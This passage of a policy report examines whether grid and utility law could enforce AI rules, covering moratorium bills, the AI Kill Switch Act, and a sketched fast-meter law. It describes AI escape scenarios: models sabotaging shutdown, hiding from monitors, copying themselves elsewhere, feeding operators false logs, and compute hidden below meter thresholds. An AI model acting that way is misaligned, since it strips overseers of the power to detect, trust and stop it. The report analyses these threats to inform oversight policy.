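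Even a temporary exit from the grid could cover the years that matter most, when a campus is large enough to host frontier training runs. If the largest training runs keep growing at their recent rate, a 500 MW campus can host one only until some time in 2027. Meta plans to keep its El Paso site off-grid for five years. A developer with a similar plan could finish all of its campus's frontier training runs before connecting to the grid.

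## Could grid rules be used to enforce AI policy?

A data center that stays on the grid has to satisfy its utility and its regulators, but none of them has general authority over AI. A state commission can make a developer pay for its wires or smooth its power draw, but it almost certainly can't require the developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, or cut the power if the developer refuses. That would take a new law, and none of the main federal proposals of 2026 has passed.

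### What the law lets a utility or regulator do

A utility's duty to serve everyone in its territory comes from state laws such as section 37.151 of the Texas Utilities Code, which also requires continuous and adequate service. If a utility refused a customer because of the model the customer was training, the customer could complain to the state commission and would probably win.

Utilities also have to treat similar customers alike. Section 205 of the Federal Power Act bars "undue" preference or prejudice in the services FERC regulates, and section 4905.35 of the Ohio Revised Code has a similar ban for utilities in that state. The word "undue" leaves room for a separate data center tariff, because large campuses create unusual costs and risks for the grid, but much less room for a rule about what the servers compute. If two 500 MW campuses both use batteries to keep their draw flat, they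 affect the grid in the same way, even if one is training a frontier model and the other is answering users' questions.

A regulator can act only for the purposes in its statute. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), civil rights groups wanted FERC's predecessor to ban job discrimination at the companies it regulated. The Supreme Court read the commission's duty to act in the public interest in light of the law's main aim, plentiful energy at reasonable prices. The commission could consider discrimination only where it affected the rates customers paid. By the same reasoning, FERC can act on AI's effect on electricity prices or reliability, but not on the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon.

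Two later rulings make it harder for a federal agency to stretch its powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it rejected a census question because the government's stated reason was contrived. If an agency invented a reliability problem to slow an AI company, a court might reject its action for the same reason.

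The split between federal and state authority is another problem. Section 201 of the Federal Power Act leaves retail sales to the states, so FERC couldn't attach AI conditions to a data center's retail service. A state legislature could, but Congress might override it. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to preempt state AI laws it considers too burdensome, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026).

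A 1983 case about nuclear power suggests what could happen then. California had banned new reactors until the federal government found a way to dispose of their waste. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, but in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*, the Supreme Court upheld the ban because California's reasons were economic, and said a ban based on safety would have been invalid. If Congress gave the federal government the same exclusive power over AI safety, a state could probably still pause data centers to protect its grid, but a pause meant to prevent dangerous training might be struck down. States therefore have a legal reason to justify their rules in terms of electricity, even if their concern is AI.

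### AI conditions on federal land

President Biden tried another route in Executive Order 14141, which he signed on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. The text is in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). Biden told the Departments of Defense and Energy to look for at least three sites each that they could lease to companies for frontier AI data centers. Applicants would have to describe the frontier training they planned to do there. The departments were then to write several AI conditions into the leases, as far as the law allowed:

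- The company would follow security standards for its facilities and data, including model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- It would sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help evaluate the risks of models that it developed or ran at the site.
- It would report who was investing in the site and in the AI models there, and limit the role of investors whom the government considered a security risk.

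It would also have to buy enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour.

The government could ask for all this because it would have been the landlord. Such terms are much easier to defend in court than a condition on utility service, because a company that disliked them could build on private land. But that also meant they applied only to companies that wanted a federal site. The terms were also modest, since an agreement to help with evaluations doesn't let anyone stop a training run.

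President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, about five months before the target date for starting construction. His replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), still offers federal land but has no AI safety conditions. It also directs the government to offer loans, grants and tax incentives to large data center projects, so a later president could attach AI conditions to money as well as land. Trump's order defines a data center project partly by its computing, as one that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data generation.

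### A moratorium that names AI dangers

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on March 25, 2026, would go much further. It would ban the construction or upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions. One condition is that the federal government must review and approve AI products before their release. Others concern jobs, electricity bills, the environment and local consent. The bill's findings cite AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity, along with warnings from the heads of AI companies.

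The bill counts a site as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 MW and either delivers at least 20 kW to a single server rack or cools its equipment with liquid. Inspectors could apply this second test from building plans, without knowing what the servers do. Microsoft's 140 kW racks would easily meet it. So would some bitcoin mines that submerge their machines in liquid, and some scientific supercomputers.

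The ban would apply to new construction, so existing campuses could still be used for training. At recent growth rates, the largest training runs would outgrow New Carlisle, the largest campus, around the end of 2027. Until then, the ban would limit the number of large runs more than their size.

The bill wouldn't change grid connection rules. The Secretary of Energy would enforce the bill through subpoenas, inspections and conditions on future permits, and would publish each site's energy use every quarter.

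Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows it pending in committee at the end of August. The Los Angeles Times reported in March that most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea. Critics such as Senator John Fetterman feared it would give China the lead in AI.

Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, and two weeks later a group of current and incoming House members urged Congress to pass the bill, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Republican Senator Josh Hawley has also called for a moratorium. The economist Matt Hasan warned in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) that lawmakers who want data centers to cover their own costs won't necessarily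 vote to halt construction. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it.

States have acted faster, but mostly for other reasons. New York paused data centers of more than 50 MW for up to a year to protect its environment and grid (Associated Press, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026). By July, fourteen state legislatures had considered bills to restrict data centers (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Maryland now reviews projects of 25 MW or more on five principles, including grid protection and community voice (CBS News, *Moore signs executive order establishing Maryland's data center policy*), but none of the five is about what the AI could do.

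### Who would shut down a dangerous AI?

The AI Kill Switch Act, the best-developed federal shutdown proposal, would not cut off electricity. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in July 2026. It would require large AI companies to build ways of restricting or shutting down their own models. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide when to use them, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, to justify an order the secretary would have to find, for example, that a model had sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hidden its actions from monitoring systems, or unintentionally caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The response would have to be proportionate, so the first order might only reduce the model's computing power.

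The company would carry out the order. If it refused, it could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). A 500 MW campus could earn about $16 million a day at the Microsoft–Nebius price, so a company with several such campuses might lose more by shutting down than by paying the fine.

Other bills are less specific or less advanced. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* lists an AI Emergency Button Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write standards for controlling AI agents. In September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill also called the AI Emergency Button Act. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) thinks it remains unclear who would trigger these switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

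Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examine the electrical option directly. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a rogue AI's power quickly. They treat a power cut as the last of six possible responses:

| Response | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the model | The AI hides what it is doing |
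| Cut its network access or passwords | Developer or cloud company | The AI has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| Shut down the building | Data center operator | The operator refuses, or a court order takes too long |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet and data center companies | One route remains open |
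| Cut the grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI is running abroad |

In one hypothetical scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a shared data center. The AI breaks into hundreds of organizations and feeds the firm false logs, so the firm sees nothing wrong. The original developer has no control over this copy.

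The AI Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't help much in this case. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the AI system and offer it to outside users, and a mid-sized firm is unlikely to qualify. If the AI ran on 100 H100s, it would draw about 150 kW, or 0.3 percent of the load in a shared 50 MW building. To stop it by cutting the power, the utility would have to cut off everyone else's computing in the building too. The building might also be too small for large-load rules to apply.

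Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is a court order to the companies involved. Because the firm's logs would be false, a judge would need evidence from another source, such as the organizations under attack. Courts can move quickly, and the bitcoin miners won a restraining order in a day, but an AI that can copy itself to another data center would need much less than a day to do so.

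Section 215A of the Federal Power Act might apply if the AI attacked the grid itself. It lets the President declare a grid security emergency, after which the Secretary of Energy can order measures to protect the grid for up to 15 days at a time. The definition of such an emergency includes a "malicious act using electronic communication". Lawyers could dispute whether an AI acting on its own commits a malicious act, and the definition wouldn't cover an AI that was robbing hospitals but leaving the grid alone.

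An AI company that still controls its systems can usually stop them faster and more precisely with software than by cutting the power. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI set a goal of creating "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Cutting the power makes most sense when the company can't or won't act, the hardware is all in one known place, and the site has little backup power.

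### Arguments over using the grid

The grid is attractive to AI policymakers because a few organizations deal with almost every large new site. ERCOT and the six operators that received FERC's 2026 orders serve more than two-thirds of the country's load. Utilities learn of a campus months or years before training can start there. They already have meters and contracts, and AEP Ohio's sworn statement about foreign adversaries shows that a contract can include a security condition. An AI regulator would need years to build the same system from nothing.

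Other repetitive computing can look like training, even in readings from a fast meter. That rules out automatic penalties based on power data alone. These false matches matter less if a regulator uses the data to decide which sites to inspect, since few sites are large enough for a frontier run.

Competition between states is a problem for any rule that causes delay. CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities* reports that opponents of the state's seven new laws argued they would send investment and jobs elsewhere. Competition is less of a problem for a cheap rule. If fast meters added $1 million to the cost of a 500 MW campus, the campus would earn that back in about an hour and a half at the Microsoft–Nebius price. No developer would move to another state to save so little, although it might move to avoid what the meters could reveal. A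 federal minimum standard would remove that incentive within the United States.

Developers can also leave the grid or the country. To deter moves abroad, Sanders's bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The ban would depend on strict enforcement, and American chipmakers could lose a lot of business. Leaving the grid is harder to address through grid rules, and some politicians want more developers to do it. Newsweek reports that the GRID Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in February, would require data centers to have their own power source. Utilities would then lose control over them, though Congress would gain some information because the bill would also make data centers publish their utility use.

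The most worrying objection is that the government could misuse this power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the government is "far more likely" to use a kill switch in the wrong ways than to solve an emergency with it. Cutting electricity makes this danger worse because it affects everything in the building. The Texas freeze shows that a governor can hold up hundreds of projects with a letter. An official with open-ended power over AI campuses could punish a company for its politics or favor its rival. A wrongful one-week shutdown of a 500 MW campus would cost about $110 million in revenue, more than the damage that could trigger an order under the AI Kill Switch Act.

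Courts and narrow legal tests can reduce this risk, but they also slow the response to a real emergency. This trade-off is much easier to manage when regulators have authority to inspect electricity data than when they have authority to cut off supply. A regulator that wrongly inspects a company's data does some harm, but the computing continues and the company can challenge the decision afterwards. A better starting point is therefore a law that gives regulators information but no new authority to disconnect anyone for AI reasons.

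### An illustration: a law that requires a fast meter

A state commission may already have enough authority to require a fast meter for reliability, since large computing loads can disturb the grid. It would need new legislation to let anyone use the readings for AI policy. The following sketch is an illustration, not an existing bill:

1. A utility may not switch on a new or expanded site with more than 50 MW of computing load until it has a sealed meter on the grid supply. If the site has equipment that smooths its draw, it must have another meter between that equipment and the servers.
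2. Each meter must take at least 120 readings a second. The operator must keep them for a year and send the state commission a digital fingerprint of them every minute.
3. The utility and the commission may use the readings to protect the grid. A body that another law makes responsible for AI may obtain them with a court order, and only to check compliance with that law.
4. If an operator disables or tampers with a meter, the commission may stop the site from increasing its load, and may suspend service after a hearing.

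A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a set of data. If anyone changes a single reading, the recalculated fingerprint will no longer match. Each fingerprint would also include the one before it, so nobody could remove an hour of readings unnoticed. Nobody could work out the load from the fingerprint, so a company could keep its detailed readings on site until a court ordered it to hand them over. At four bytes per reading, each meter would produce about 15 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory card.

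Fingerprints wouldn't detect power that a developer routed around the meter. The utility could check for this by comparing the fast meter's monthly total with its own billing meter's. If each meter were accurate to within 0.5 percent, their totals at a 500 MW site could differ by the equivalent of about 5 MW without any tampering. A developer could therefore run about 3,300 H100s undetected, far too few for a frontier training run.

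The sketch addresses each legal obstacle in a limited way. The first and fourth provisions create an explicit exception to the duty to serve. Bitcoin mines and AI campuses would face the same rule, so the law wouldn't discriminate between types of computing. The third provision gives officials legal authority to use the data for AI purposes. A state could pass all four because they concern retail customers. If Congress later preempted state AI laws, the metering rule could survive as protection for the grid.

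This law would only preserve evidence for use under a separate AI law that limited training runs. It wouldn't cover existing campuses that never expand. It would also miss off-grid campuses, unless legislators attached the same duty to another approval those campuses need, such as an air permit.
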